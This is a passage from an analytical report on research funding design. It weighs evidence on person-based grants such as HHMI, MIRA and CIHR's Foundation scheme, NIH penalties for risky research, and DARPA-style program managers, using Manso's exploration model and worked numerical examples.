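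A funder could recover some of this by spending part of the savings on better review, as Luebber and colleagues suggest. They cite estimates that reliable scores need ten or twelve reviewers per proposal. If two reviewers achieve a correlation of 0.5 and their errors are independent, twelve would achieve about 0.82. The winners of the draw-first procedure would then be 0.95 standard deviations above average, not far short of ordinary review with two reviewers. The ten extra reviewers would cost about €0.4 million, out of an estimated saving of almost €9 million. This looks worth the money for a funder worried mainly about noise and wasted effort.

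A draw before review is less good for unconventional proposals, because a penalty that reviewers share affects the outcome more when each proposal has more reviewers. The draw still helps these proposals indirectly, by letting reviewers be less selective. Suppose that 20% of applicants have unconventional proposals, and that these score 0.78 standard deviations lower than equally good conventional ones, as in the earlier example. They would receive about 3% of awards if reviewers chose the top 2.5% of everyone, and about 8% if reviewers chose the top 30% of a random 500. As before, they would get the same share if the draw came after review.

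It is unknown whether anything like this happened in Freiraum. The foundation did not let Luebber and colleagues read the full proposals, so they could not measure their quality or novelty.

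## Funding people instead of projects: Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees compared

In every scheme described so far, someone judges a proposal, even if chance settles part of the decision. A person-based grant funds a researcher on the strength of their record and promise and lets them change projects, so no panel has to approve an unconventional idea. The best-known evidence comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US funder of biomedical research. Its investigators published many more highly cited papers than similar NIH grantees, but it is unclear how much of the difference was due to HHMI's way of funding.

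### A model of when researchers explore

The economic argument for such grants comes from Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*. In Manso's model, a researcher works for two periods, and in each one can use either a conventional method or a new one. The conventional method succeeds with a known probability $p_1$. Nobody knows the new method's probability of success, $p_2$. The new method is less likely to succeed at the first attempt, but if it does succeed, it is probably the better method:

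$$E[p_2] < p_1 < E[p_2\mid \text{success}]$$

Manso defines exploitation as using the conventional method both times. Exploration means trying the new method first, then keeping it if it succeeds or going back to the conventional one if it fails.

Suppose the conventional method works half the time. The new idea has a 35% chance of being right, in which case it always succeeds, and otherwise it always fails. Exploitation then produces one success on average over the two periods. Exploration produces

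$$0.35 + 0.35\times 1 + 0.65\times 0.5 = 1.025$$

so it is slightly better, even though the first attempt will probably fail. A longer horizon increases the advantage, because a good idea keeps paying off. Over four periods, exploration produces 2.375 successes and exploitation two.

Whether the researcher explores depends on the funder's rules. The table shows how many successes the researcher can expect to get credit for under different rules.

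| Funder's rule | Exploitation | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Funds both periods and counts every success | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| Stops the money after a failure in the first period | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Funds both periods but counts only the second | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| Funds both periods but gives no feedback on the first | 1.00 | 0.85 |

If a funder cuts researchers off after an early failure, the conventional method is the better choice for them. Ignoring early results and rewarding later ones favors exploring a new method instead. Researchers also need feedback, because exploring is valuable when they can learn whether to continue. Without feedback, the best they can do is return to the conventional method, whether or not the new one worked.

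Manso also accounts for the effort each method requires, and works out the cheapest contract that gets the researcher to explore. This contract pays nothing for early success, since conventional work is the most likely way to achieve it, and pays well for later success, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even reward early failure, because failure is then the best sign that the researcher tried something new. Manso proves that a series of short contracts can't achieve the same result.

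Under this model, funders may still have reason to cut some people off, because the threat of losing funding also discourages researchers from doing no work. Manso finds that the threat can increase or reduce exploration overall. Tolerance is therefore safest with researchers who would work hard anyway.

The theory has some experimental support, though it comes from a laboratory setting where participants weren't risking their careers. Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, gave people a task in which they could refine a known strategy or search for a better one. Those whose pay depended only on their results in the second half innovated more and performed better than those on fixed wages or ordinary performance pay.

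A model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, which the science blog Nintil discusses, implies instead that a funder can get the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. Nintil replies that the model assumes a fixed supply of projects, whereas researchers won't propose slow projects if they expect the funder to stop them. This objection seems right, and it is the main reason to look at how researchers behave under real contracts.

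### The two contracts

HHMI's contract closely resembles the one Manso's model recommends. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested the theory in *Incentives and Creativity* by comparing that contract with the R01, the NIH's standard project grant.

| | HHMI appointment | NIH R01 grant |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder chooses | A person | A project with defined deliverables |
| Length | Five years, renewable | Three to five years, renewable |
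| First review | Lenient | Like any other review |
| If the funder doesn't renew | Two-year phase-down | The money stops |
| Feedback | Detailed, from leading scientists | More limited |

The first HHMI review has a reputation for being lax. According to Azoulay and colleagues, investigators think the reviewers mainly want to see that they have started new projects with uncertain payoffs. The second review depends much more on what the investigators have achieved. Tolerance first and rewards later is also the best order according to the model. Nintil puts the renewal rate above 80% and the median length of support at 16 years.

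Nintil also points out that the contrast is less sharp than the study suggests. Azoulay and colleagues describe the typical R01 as lasting three years, but they pooled grants going back to 1960, and fewer than 10% of R01s now run three years or less. HHMI investigators also continue to apply for R01s, so the study compares NIH-funded scientists with HHMI investigators who can also have NIH funding.

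### How the study made the groups comparable

Azoulay and colleagues compared the 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995 with a control group of 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied on NIH funding.

The future investigators were well ahead of the controls before their appointments. In the study's figures, as Nintil presents them, they had published 1.3 times as many papers, and 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% by citations. A simple comparison of later output would count this head start as an effect of HHMI funding.

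Azoulay and colleagues dealt with the problem in two steps, starting with propensity weighting. They estimated each scientist's probability $p$ of receiving an appointment from characteristics such as career age, gender, type of laboratory, NIH funding and the number of high-impact papers since becoming independent. They dropped scientists who had no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 controls. They then gave more weight to controls with a higher $p$. The weight in this method is usually proportional to $p/(1-p)$, so a control with an estimated 50% chance of appointment counts 19 times as much as one with a 5% chance.

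The second step was a difference-in-differences estimate, the method that Thomas and colleagues used for the British Academy's draw. Let $\Delta Y$ be the change in a scientist's output from before the appointment to after it, or over the same years for a control. In simplified form, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{69}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{HHMI}} \Delta Y_i \;-\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{controls}} w_j\,\Delta Y_j$$

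where the weights $w_j$ add up to one. This equals the effect of the appointment if the investigators would otherwise have followed the same path as the weighted controls.

### What changed after the appointment

The estimated effects were very large, especially for the most-cited papers.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | +55% |
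| Papers in the top 1% by citations | +97% |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's own worst earlier paper | +35% |

The gap between the groups appeared only after four or five years. This fits the idea that exploration takes time to produce results, and it means an evaluation at the end of a normal grant would have found almost no difference between them.

Azoulay and colleagues rely heavily on the increase in flops, the papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before. They argue that if HHMI simply picked rising stars, those stars should not fail more often. I think this argument would be stronger if flops had risen faster than total output.

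The number of flops rose by 35% and the total number of papers by 39%, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. A scientist who wrote more papers of the same kind would show a similar increase in flops. But the share of papers in the top 1% rose by about 40%.

After their appointments, the investigators' papers used somewhat newer subject keywords than the controls' papers and overlapped about 10% less with the topics of their own earlier work. Journals from a wider range of fields cited them. The shift in topic is the most relevant result here because it suggests that the investigators used their freedom to change projects. Nintil considers the result on newer keywords weak, since the effect is tiny and is not statistically significant in the simpler version of the analysis.

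NIH reviewers also scored the HHMI investigators' grant applications more harshly, even though these scientists were producing more top papers. This is the closest the study comes to showing that HHMI supported work that ordinary review would have turned down. But the scores may also be lower because scientists with secure funding put less effort into their applications, or because reviewers prefer to fund someone who needs the money more.

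### Selection and luck

HHMI looks for promise, which may not show up in a publication record. Its panel first narrows the field mostly on visible achievements, such as NIH funding and a major paper that the scientist's mentor did not co-author, and later interviews candidates. If the interviewers can tell who is about to do something important, those scientists would have outperformed controls with the same record even without HHMI funding.

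Azoulay and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they offer three replies:

- Before the appointments, the two groups were very similar in how new their topics were and how widely other fields cited them, so the investigators did not yet look like bolder explorers.
- Panels of much the same kind of people choose the winners of the early-career prizes, and they are presumably about as good at spotting explorers.
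- Scientists could not apply to HHMI themselves. Universities nominated them and had few slots, which makes it less likely that explorers sought out the programme.

The last reply is weaker than it looks because, as Nintil argues, a university that knows what HHMI likes will nominate that kind of scientist. HHMI has since let scientists apply directly, so the reply would not apply to a study of recent cohorts.

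Nintil's main objection is that the statistical model explains only 16% of the variation in who received an appointment. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the panels described earlier certainly make noisy choices, and if the other 84% were pure chance, the study would be close to a randomized experiment. But some of that 84% must be the panel's judgement of things the researchers did not measure, and nobody knows how much.

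Weighting can also create an apparent effect out of luck. Suppose that future investigators averaged four top papers in the years before appointment and the controls averaged two, and that half of any scientist's distance from the group's average is luck. The weighting favours controls who also had about four. On average, those controls will produce only three in the next period, because their luck won't last. If the investigators continue to produce four, they will appear to publish 33% more top papers even if HHMI had no effect. (The investigators probably had some good luck too, which would make this error smaller.)

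Nintil makes the same point using fund managers as an example. The few good ones and the many lucky ones have records that look identical until the lucky ones' results get worse. In the study's graph, the controls' output of top papers does decline, and Azoulay and colleagues do not explain why.

A plain difference-in-differences estimate puts the increase in top-1% papers at 43% instead of 97%. A lower estimate would be expected if the controls' earlier success was partly luck that didn't last, but it doesn't prove this. The plain estimate is also open to question because it assumes that two groups with very different records would have grown in parallel. An effect of around 40% would still be impressive, though unmeasured differences in promise could explain some of that too.

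### Money, prestige and students

Even if the appointment caused the whole difference, that may be partly or entirely because HHMI investigators got more money, rather than because they had more freedom. Nintil puts HHMI's support at about $1 million a year, and its figures imply that an average R01 is worth roughly $350,000. An investigator with the appointment and one R01 would therefore have 93% more money than a control with two R01s. With 39% more papers and 97% more top-1% papers, the investigator would produce 28% fewer papers per dollar and about the same number of top-1% papers per dollar. Using the plain estimate of 43% more top-1% papers, the investigator would produce about a quarter fewer of them per dollar.

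On these rough figures, the results are compatible with HHMI getting no more science per dollar than the NIH. Nintil reports a similar pattern for the NIH's own Pioneer Award, whose winners published more than matched grantees but not more per dollar.

Extra money usually has a small effect on output, which counts in HHMI's favour. The study of NIH applications mentioned earlier estimated that a standard research grant raises later publications by about 7%. Money alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 39% increase, unless a large and secure budget does more than one extra grant. It is even less likely to explain why the investigators changed topics.

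Prestige could also inflate the results if other scientists cite a paper because its author is an HHMI investigator. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) tested this in *Matthew* by looking at papers that investigators had published before their appointments. The appointments could not have improved these papers, so any extra citations afterwards must come from status. The boost was small and short-lived, so prestige probably didn't inflate the results much.

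HHMI laboratories trained about five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the controls' laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that talented young researchers with a taste for exploration may seek out HHMI laboratories. If so, part of the effect comes from moving good students from one laboratory to another, and a funder that gave everyone the same terms could not reproduce that part.

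### Whether the approach would scale

Azoulay has said it is unclear how well HHMI's model would scale, and there are good reasons for doubt. HHMI supports about 250 investigators, whereas tens of thousands of scientists have held R01s. HHMI's investigators have outstanding records and would probably work hard under any contract. In Manso's model, a lenient contract is riskier with people who might not work hard. Leading scientists would also find it hard to give thousands of grantees detailed feedback.

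A larger problem for unconventional work is that HHMI judges people partly by what conventional reviewers have already approved. It treats NIH funding as a sign that a candidate can manage a laboratory, and it looks for a high-impact paper. A scientist whose unusual ideas the NIH has repeatedly rejected will look weak on both counts. Person-based funding therefore stops panels from penalizing a scientist's next idea, but it can still penalize the scientist for ideas that panels rejected earlier. The researcher's record acts as a threshold, like the pass mark a proposal must reach to enter a funding lottery.

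The study also can't show that the extra work was correct, and it did not follow up scientists whom HHMI turned down.

### Whether NIH renewals penalize risk

The case for HHMI's contract depends partly on the claim that the NIH punishes failed risks. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) tested this claim on 103,164 cycles of R01 and equivalent grants held by 37,222 investigators between 1980 and 2015. The NIH renewed 45% of these cycles, about half the rate at HHMI.

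The study used the papers from each grant cycle to measure risk in four ways, and checked whether riskier cycles were less likely to lead to a renewal. It controlled for the investigator's age, gender, degree, citations and past funding, the institution's funding, the year, the length of the grant and the review committee. The table gives the difference in renewal rates, in percentage points, between grants in the extreme tenths and those in the middle.

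| Measure | What it captures | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Distance in citation rank between the grant's best- and worst-cited papers | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the grant's work without citing what it built on | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs that are new to the investigator | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
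| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs that no comparable grantee's abstract uses | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

Riskier grants did worse on every measure, and the gaps are large relative to the average renewal rate of 45%. But more than half of each gap comes from the safest grants doing unusually well, so the NIH seems to reward caution at least as much as it penalizes risk.

The result that matters most for person-based funding is that investigators who moved into topics new to them were less likely to keep their grants. The penalty was about as large when the original proposal had announced the move. Changing direction meets HHMI's stated expectations of its investigators, whereas an R01 holder who does so apparently puts the next renewal at risk.

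Azoulay and Greenblatt do not claim to have found a causal effect. The main difficulty is that they infer risk from results. A grant with one very poorly cited paper counts as risky, but it may just have included some bad work, in which case reviewers would be right to mark it down. They also have to assume that a project that was risky in one cycle stays risky in the next. Some investigators never applied for renewal, though NIH figures suggest that most did. On the other hand, the data include only proposals that had won funding and produced papers. If panels reject the riskiest proposals at the start, the true penalty is larger than the one measured here.

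### Risk and novelty are different

Azoulay and Greenblatt also measured novelty, as the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. Grants with higher novelty were more likely to be renewed, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk.

This seems to contradict the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which the most novel proposals scored lower, but the two studies cover different stages of research. Boudreau's evaluators read short plans for work that nobody had done. NIH reviewers at renewal can see what the investigator has published, and Azoulay and Greenblatt left out grants that produced no papers. Reviewers may well distrust a new combination of ideas before it works and like it afterwards. The combinations in Boudreau's experiment were also completely new, whereas a pair that first appeared two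 years ago may already be fashionable.

Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that research can be novel without being risky. Their example is the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. The idea went against decades of medical opinion but was straightforward to test. Funders may prefer this "safe" kind of novelty, which looks innovative and will probably produce a result.

### Whether the penalty is too large

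Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two arguments that the penalty for risk is excessive, though some penalty could be reasonable because many risky projects fail. The first is that the penalty is larger for new investigators and, on some measures, for more novel research, where reviewers know least about what a project might be worth and so have the most to learn from letting it continue. In a later version of the paper's abstract, they write cautiously that the penalty "tends to be sharper" for novel research.

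Azoulay and Greenblatt's second argument compares grants that won renewal. On all four measures, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more, although the result reversed for extreme outcomes after controls for earlier productivity. They argue that if the risky grants that win renewal do better than the safe ones, reviewers must be holding risky grants to a higher standard.

This doesn't quite follow. Suppose that safe and risky projects are equally good on average, but that the value of risky ones varies twice as much. A fair panel funds every project above the average. If values follow a bell curve, the funded safe projects will average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the funded risky ones 1.6, both measured in the safe projects' standard deviation. The risky winners look better only because their range is wider. To show bias, one would have to compare the risky and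 safe grants that only just won renewal.

In a proposal published by Brookings (2023), Azoulay suggests that the NIH use its data on rejected applications to check whether the penalty also appears when researchers first apply. He also suggests that the agency run randomized trials of changes to peer review.

### Mario Capecchi's third project

The rejected gene-targeting project described at the start of this report shows how freedom to move money can save novel work that is correct. In *Gene Targeting*, Capecchi explains why he trusted the idea more than the reviewers did. In the late 1970s he injected DNA into the nuclei of mammalian cells with tiny glass needles. When he injected many copies of a DNA segment, they ended up in the cell's chromosome joined head to tail. His laboratory proved that the cell had lined up matching sequences and joined them, a process called homologous recombination.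 Most biologists had assumed that this process only shuffled genes in the cells that make sperm and eggs.

Capecchi reasoned that if ordinary cells could match injected copies of a gene to each other, they could also match an injected copy to their own gene. Researchers could then alter any gene they chose.

The NIH's reviewers were right that the new DNA would rarely reach its target. In later work with mouse cells, only about one insertion in 1,000 was in the right place. But the reviewers wrongly concluded that such a rare event was useless. Capecchi designed the experiments to detect targeting at very low rates and planned to improve the rate afterwards. In the late 1980s his laboratory published a method that kills most of the cells in which the DNA has landed in the wrong place. Within a few years, researchers had used gene targeting to study over 300 genes in mice.

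Capecchi diverted money from the other projects in the same grant to pay for the early work. Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience* quotes him as writing that without strong data within four years, "our NIH funding would have come to an abrupt end."

Capecchi did this work on an NIH project grant and only later became an HHMI investigator. The case is therefore better evidence for letting researchers move money, which project grants sometimes allow in practice, than for HHMI's particular contract. A person-based grant would have given him more time. He had convincing results by 1984, just as the grant was due for renewal. If the work had taken six years, an HHMI investigator would probably have survived a lenient first review, while an NIH grantee would probably have lost the laboratory's funding.

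The freedom also depended on already having a grant, so a researcher who had proposed only the third project would have had no money to divert.

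## What happened when other funders chose people

HHMI's investigators had outstanding records before their appointments, so their results reveal little about what the same freedom would do for most scientists. Funders in the US and Canada have since offered person-based grants to other groups, some of them much larger. Evaluations of these grants provide little evidence that the freedom itself made anyone explore more. The Canadian scheme also showed that reviewers who judge people can turn down good ideas because the applicant lacks the right record.

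### The NIH's Pioneer Award

The NIH Director's Pioneer Award is the agency's closest equivalent to an HHMI appointment. According to Nintil, each award is about $700,000 a year for five years, and around 11 people win one each year, compared with about 20 new HHMI investigators. The NIH commissioned an evaluation that used citations and expert opinion to compare the winners' research with work funded by HHMI and by R01 grants. The NIH reports that the winners' research was more innovative than R01 research and had more impact. After an adjustment for total funding, it was similar to HHMI research on both counts.

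The comparison with R01 holders has the same weaknesses as the HHMI study. The NIH chooses Pioneers because they seem unusually innovative, so experts who later find their work innovative may only be confirming that the panel chose well. Pioneers also receive about twice the money of an average R01, and they did not publish more per dollar than matched grantees.

A Pioneer Award lasts five years, whereas HHMI supports its investigators for a median of 16. If Pioneer awardees and HHMI investigators really did equally innovative work for the money, the extra years may matter less than Manso's model implies. But both groups are small elites, so the comparison can't show what would happen with ordinary grantees.

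### MIRA, a person-based grant for most of an institute's scientists

The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of the NIH that supports much of its basic research, has gone furthest in extending the approach. NIGMS's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)* describes a grant that funds a laboratory's whole research programme instead of specific projects, generally for five years. Holders must give up their other NIGMS grants. According to Genes to Genomes, a genetics blog, NIGMS promised that it would generally adjust budgets at renewal rather than end funding, but scientists with several R01s could expect less money in total.

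*Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation* (Randolph, 2026) reports that in 2025, MIRA funded over 70% of the institute's holders of R01-type grants and provided over 95% of the institute's new awards to early-career investigators. So a public funder can evidently run person-based grants on a large scale.

The first renewals came in the 2021 fiscal year. NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) compares them with R01 renewals.

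| | R01 | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal rate, established investigators | 48% | 94% |
| Renewal rate, investigators whose first grant was an early-career one | 33% | 72% |
| Median new award, established investigators | $217,000 a year | $260,000 a year |
| Median new award, early-career investigators | $210,000 a year | $250,000 a year |

The 94% is not a fair comparison, because NIGMS at first limited established applicants to those who had two of its R01s or one worth over $400,000 a year. The early-career figures are more useful, because MIRA and R01 holders had faced roughly similar competition. NIGMS funded 29% of early-career MIRA applications in the first two years, and had funded 25% of early-career R01 applications in 2015. Yet the MIRA holders were more than twice as likely as the R01 holders to win renewal.

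This means that they were less likely to lose their laboratories if a project failed, and Manso's model predicts more exploration under that condition. It doesn't show that they did better science, since NIGMS had promised to be lenient.

Nobody has reported whether MIRA holders explored more. Robinson-Hamm (2022), in *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council*, describes an initial comparison of their publications and citations with those of matched R01 holders. Established MIRA holders and the earliest early-career groups published more per year, while more recent early-career groups showed no difference. MIRA holders also applied for fewer grants from other parts of the NIH, which suggests that they spent less time on applications.

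The extra papers could come from extra money, because the typical new MIRA is about 20% larger than the typical new R01. Scientists also choose which grant to seek, and matching can't fully correct for that. NIGMS promised a fuller report on outcomes for later in 2026, but a good comparison is getting harder because over 95% of new early-career awards go through MIRA, leaving hardly any early-career R01 holders at the institute to compare.

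### Whether longer grants cause exploration

HHMI has extended its appointments from five years to seven, saying that stable support lets researchers take more risk. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this idea with a survey experiment. They asked 4,175 US professors to imagine suddenly receiving a grant that they could spend on any research. The amount varied at random from $100,000 to $2 million, and the length from two to ten years. Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow, from five options:

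- riskier projects
- faster work
- projects less related to their current work
- larger versions of ongoing projects
- more accurate or reliable work

Each professor was randomly assigned a grant to imagine and did not have to compete for it, so differences in their answers reflect the grant's design rather than the kind of person who seeks it.

Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants moved professors away from new directions and towards expanding what they were already doing. Changing a grant's length or size by a realistic amount, perhaps 15–30%, shifted the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. If the effect grew in proportion, doubling a grant's length would raise the share choosing riskier projects, which was 53% overall, by about seven points.

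Myers and Tham also measured how professors trade money against time. They assumed that a grant of amount $A$ and duration $D$ is worth

$$v(A,D)=A^{\gamma}D^{1-\gamma}$$

to a researcher, and estimated $\gamma$ at about 0.8. A 1% increase in money is then worth four times as much as a 1% increase in time. Someone with $1 million for five years would give up only about $45,000 to get a sixth year. This suggests that most professors don't see the length of any one grant as a serious constraint on their work.

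Preferences varied, though, which affects who applies. Researchers cared more about money, relative to time, if they needed expensive resources, could easily get funding elsewhere, or were less averse to risk. A funder that offers longer grants with less money might therefore attract more cautious applicants, the opposite of what it wants. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects how recipients work.

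Their results weaken the claim that long grants cause exploration, and make it more plausible that HHMI's results owe a lot to selection. But they are far from decisive, because only 3% of the professors invited completed the survey, and people may not predict their own behaviour well. The experiment also varied only money and time, leaving out the leniency and feedback that HHMI combines with long grants. The survey also helps HHMI's case in one way, because if larger grants discourage new directions, HHMI's extra money is unlikely to be the reason its investigators changed topics.

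Evidence on what researchers actually did is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a study of the European Research Council, which judges both the researcher and the project. Early-career winners were more likely than unsuccessful applicants to pursue risky research afterwards, but advanced researchers who won were not. This looks like the reverse of the survey result, in which only tenured professors responded to longer grants. But the survey compared longer grants with shorter ones, whereas the European study compared having a large grant with not having one. Having a large grant probably makes the most difference to researchers who are not yet established.

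The same article describes a Japanese study that compared research funded by competitive project grants with research that universities funded from their block grants. Papers from competitive grants were more novel on average, but only among high-status scientists. Among low-status scientists, they were less novel. If the type of funding caused these differences, low-status scientists would gain most from funding without project review, but a person-based competition is likely to pass them over.

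### The Canadian experiment

In 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the country's main public funder of health research, split its open competitions into two schemes. Reviewers in the Project scheme mainly judged the research. The Foundation scheme gave established research leaders long, flexible grants, and in its first stage 75% of the score depended on the applicant's calibre. Reviewers looked closely at the research programme only in the second stage.

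In *Gender gaps in research funding are due to less favorable assessment* (2019), Witteman and colleagues used the split as a natural experiment, analysing nearly 24,000 applications. In the Project scheme, 12.9% of men's applications succeeded and 12.1% of women's, according to the limbic, a medical news site. In the Foundation scheme, the figures were 12.7% and 8.8%. Women were thus 6% less likely than men to succeed when reviewers focused on the research, and 31% less likely when reviewers focused on the person.

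Researchers chose which scheme to enter, so this was not a randomized experiment. If the women who applied to the Foundation scheme had shorter records than the men, even fair reviewers would have produced a gap. CIHR's own data, in *Key considerations for sunsetting the Foundation Grant program*, show that the gap arose at the first stage. Women's share did not fall at the second stage, where reviewers assessed the research programme.

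Other countries show a similar pattern. *Gender inequities in medical research funding is driving an exodus of women* reports that in a Dutch early-career competition, reviewers rated men higher than women as researchers but not on their proposals. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 review, finds that women generally succeed about as often as men, except when reviewers focus on the quality of the researcher.

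The Foundation scheme also favoured older applicants, large universities and biomedical research. The table gives each group's share of applicants and of grant holders. The figures for women are from before CIHR began to correct the gap. The "U15" is a group of 15 large research universities.

| Group | Foundation applicants | Foundation grant holders | Project applicants | Project grant holders |
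|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 33.8% | 25.8% | 34.2% | 33.9% |
| Outside the U15 | 9.7% | 2.1% | 11.5% | 9.2% |
| Clinical research | 18.5% | 11.5% | 18.3% | 16.4% |

The gap between institutions was larger than the gap between men and women. Applicants from outside the U15 were about a fifth as likely as those inside it to win a Foundation grant, but almost four fifths as likely to win a grant in project competitions. Some of the Foundation gap may reflect differences in ability, since leading scientists tend to move to leading universities. But smaller universities also offer less equipment, fewer students and less time for research, which weakens a scientist's record without making their next idea any worse.

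CIHR announced the end of the scheme in April 2019. Times Higher Education's *Grant reviewers ‘biased’ against female scientists, study finds* reports that CIHR had trained reviewers about unconscious bias and invited extra women to the second stage, and that success rates evened out in the following round. CIHR was unwilling to make this correction indefinitely, and the correction did not address the other imbalances.

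CIHR's *Message from the President* (2019) adds that the scheme had failed to reduce reviewers' workload. A review committee had recommended keeping it with significant changes, but the governing council voted unanimously to close it, and CIHR planned to move most of the money to project grants. Neither document gives evidence on whether Foundation grantees did more unconventional work. The closure therefore provides a lot of evidence about how the scheme chose people but very little about how long, flexible grants affect their recipients.

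### Reviewers of projects judge people too

Reviewing people and reviewing projects differ less in practice than in theory. The Research on Research Institute's *AFIRE Funders' Forum Event series (2024-2025)* describes a field experiment that the Dutch Research Council ran in an early-career competition for awards of €800,000. Half of the panelists, chosen at random, saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary of the research. The two groups' rankings did not detectably differ.

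Panels in such competitions may already choose mostly on the CV. Or a paragraph may be enough to convey the idea, in which case reviewers could still have given unusual ideas lower scores. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every panelist saw some description of the research.

A thin record also seems to count against people in project competitions. McGill University's *Potential gender bias against female researchers in peer review of research grants* (2018) describes a study of 11,624 applications to CIHR's older project competition. Applicants without previous funding received lower scores, though this may be because they wrote worse proposals. Luxembourg's national research fund, FNR, examined 1,263 applications and found that early winners were more likely to win again, but that previous funding did not raise their review scores.

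### Two ways to lose a good idea

Reviewers can reject a good idea for being odd when they judge projects, or for its author's lack of a track record when they judge people. Which mistake is more common depends largely on how often people with unconventional ideas have strong track records.

Take the earlier example of 100 equally good proposals, 20 of them unconventional, with money for 20. Suppose the funder ignores the proposals and picks 20 researchers at random from those with strong records, and that half of the conventional researchers have one. If half of the unconventional researchers do too, their expected share of awards is

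$$\frac{0.5\times20}{0.5\times80+0.5\times20}=20\%$$

or four awards, as many as they would get under an unbiased procedure. But if panels have rejected so many of their earlier ideas that only a quarter have strong records, their share falls to 5 in 45, or 11%. This is no better than the draw among all proposals that passed review. And in both cases at least half of the applicants have no chance at all, however good their ideas are.

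A false rejection based on someone's record is also likely to last longer than one based on a project. A scientist whose project is rejected can submit a different one, and a noisy panel may rate it higher. But a weak record counts against every idea the person has, and a lack of funding makes the record harder to improve.

Witteman and colleagues recommend that funders assess "the science rather than the scientist". Anonymous proposals, like those the Volkswagen Foundation used, are the strictest way to do this. This approach protects newcomers but brings back the penalty on odd ideas that person-based grants are meant to avoid. A funder worried about rejecting both newcomers and odd ideas could run both kinds of competition, as Canada did, because the two tend to reject different people. This would help established scientists with odd ideas and newcomers with conventional ones, but newcomers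 with odd ideas would still tend to fail in both.

To find out how often this happens, someone would have to follow the people funders turned down. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, is supporting two projects that might do so. "People or Projects", listed in UKRI's *ESRC 070325 Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025), will compare funding people with funding projects. The other, listed in *ESRC 180925 Data for Metascience successful research projects* (2025), will track funded and unfunded people and ideas to estimate the return on fellowships.

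## Letting a program manager choose, steer and stop projects

Every remedy described so far lets some panel veto either a proposal or a researcher. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) instead hires scientists and engineers as program managers for a few years and lets them decide which projects to fund. The best evidence on this model comes from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA. Its managers funded many projects that a ranking by score would have rejected, but it is unclear whether those projects were better than the ones they displaced.

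### How the model works

The US Department of Defense set up DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. By 2018 it had roughly 100 program managers and about $3 billion a year, according to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018). ARPA-E received its first money in 2009, and Britain has since created a similar agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

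A typical ARPA-E programme goes like this:

1. The agency hires a program director (its name for a program manager) for three years. The director spends up to 18 months talking to researchers and companies, looking for a neglected problem, and then pitches a programme to colleagues.
2. The programme gets a measurable target. One on storing electricity for the grid only considered ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, far below the prices of the time.
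3. Researchers send in short concept papers, and the agency encourages about a fifth of them to write a full proposal.
4. Outside experts score each full proposal and comment on it. Applicants can reply to the comments.
5. The director recommends a set of projects, usually with several competing approaches to the target. The head of the agency makes the formal decision and nearly always agrees.
6. The director and each team negotiate milestones and review progress every quarter. The director can change the milestones, the budget or the schedule, or recommend ending the project.

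DARPA's managers don't have to ask for outside reviews. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think ARPA-E collects them because clean energy is politically more vulnerable than defence.

Unlike HHMI, these agencies keep control of a project's direction and can stop funding it early, which in Manso's model discourages exploration. Azoulay and colleagues reply that the program manager does the exploring, by choosing an uncertain problem and several uncertain approaches to it. This is a good answer for the choice of projects but a weaker one for what happens afterwards, because a team that fears losing its money can still negotiate easy milestones.

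### Why a manager might prefer 5, 5, 1 to 4, 4, 4

Suppose a manager wants a battery at a quarter of today's price, and three reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 5. One gets 5, 5 and 1, and the other gets 4, 4 and 4. The second has the higher average, 4.0 against 3.7. But the manager only cares about hitting the target, and the chance of that may not rise evenly with the score. Say that a proposal that deserves a 5 has a 30% chance, one that deserves a 4 has a 15% chance, and one that deserves a 1 has none. If $q$ is the probability that the sceptic is right about the first proposal, its chance of hitting the target is

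$$0.3\,(1-q)$$

If each reviewer is equally likely to be right, $q$ is one third and the chance is 20%, which beats 15%. The divisive proposal is the better bet as long as the sceptic is less than 50% likely to be right. The manager can judge how likely that is by reading the sceptic's comments and the applicants' reply.

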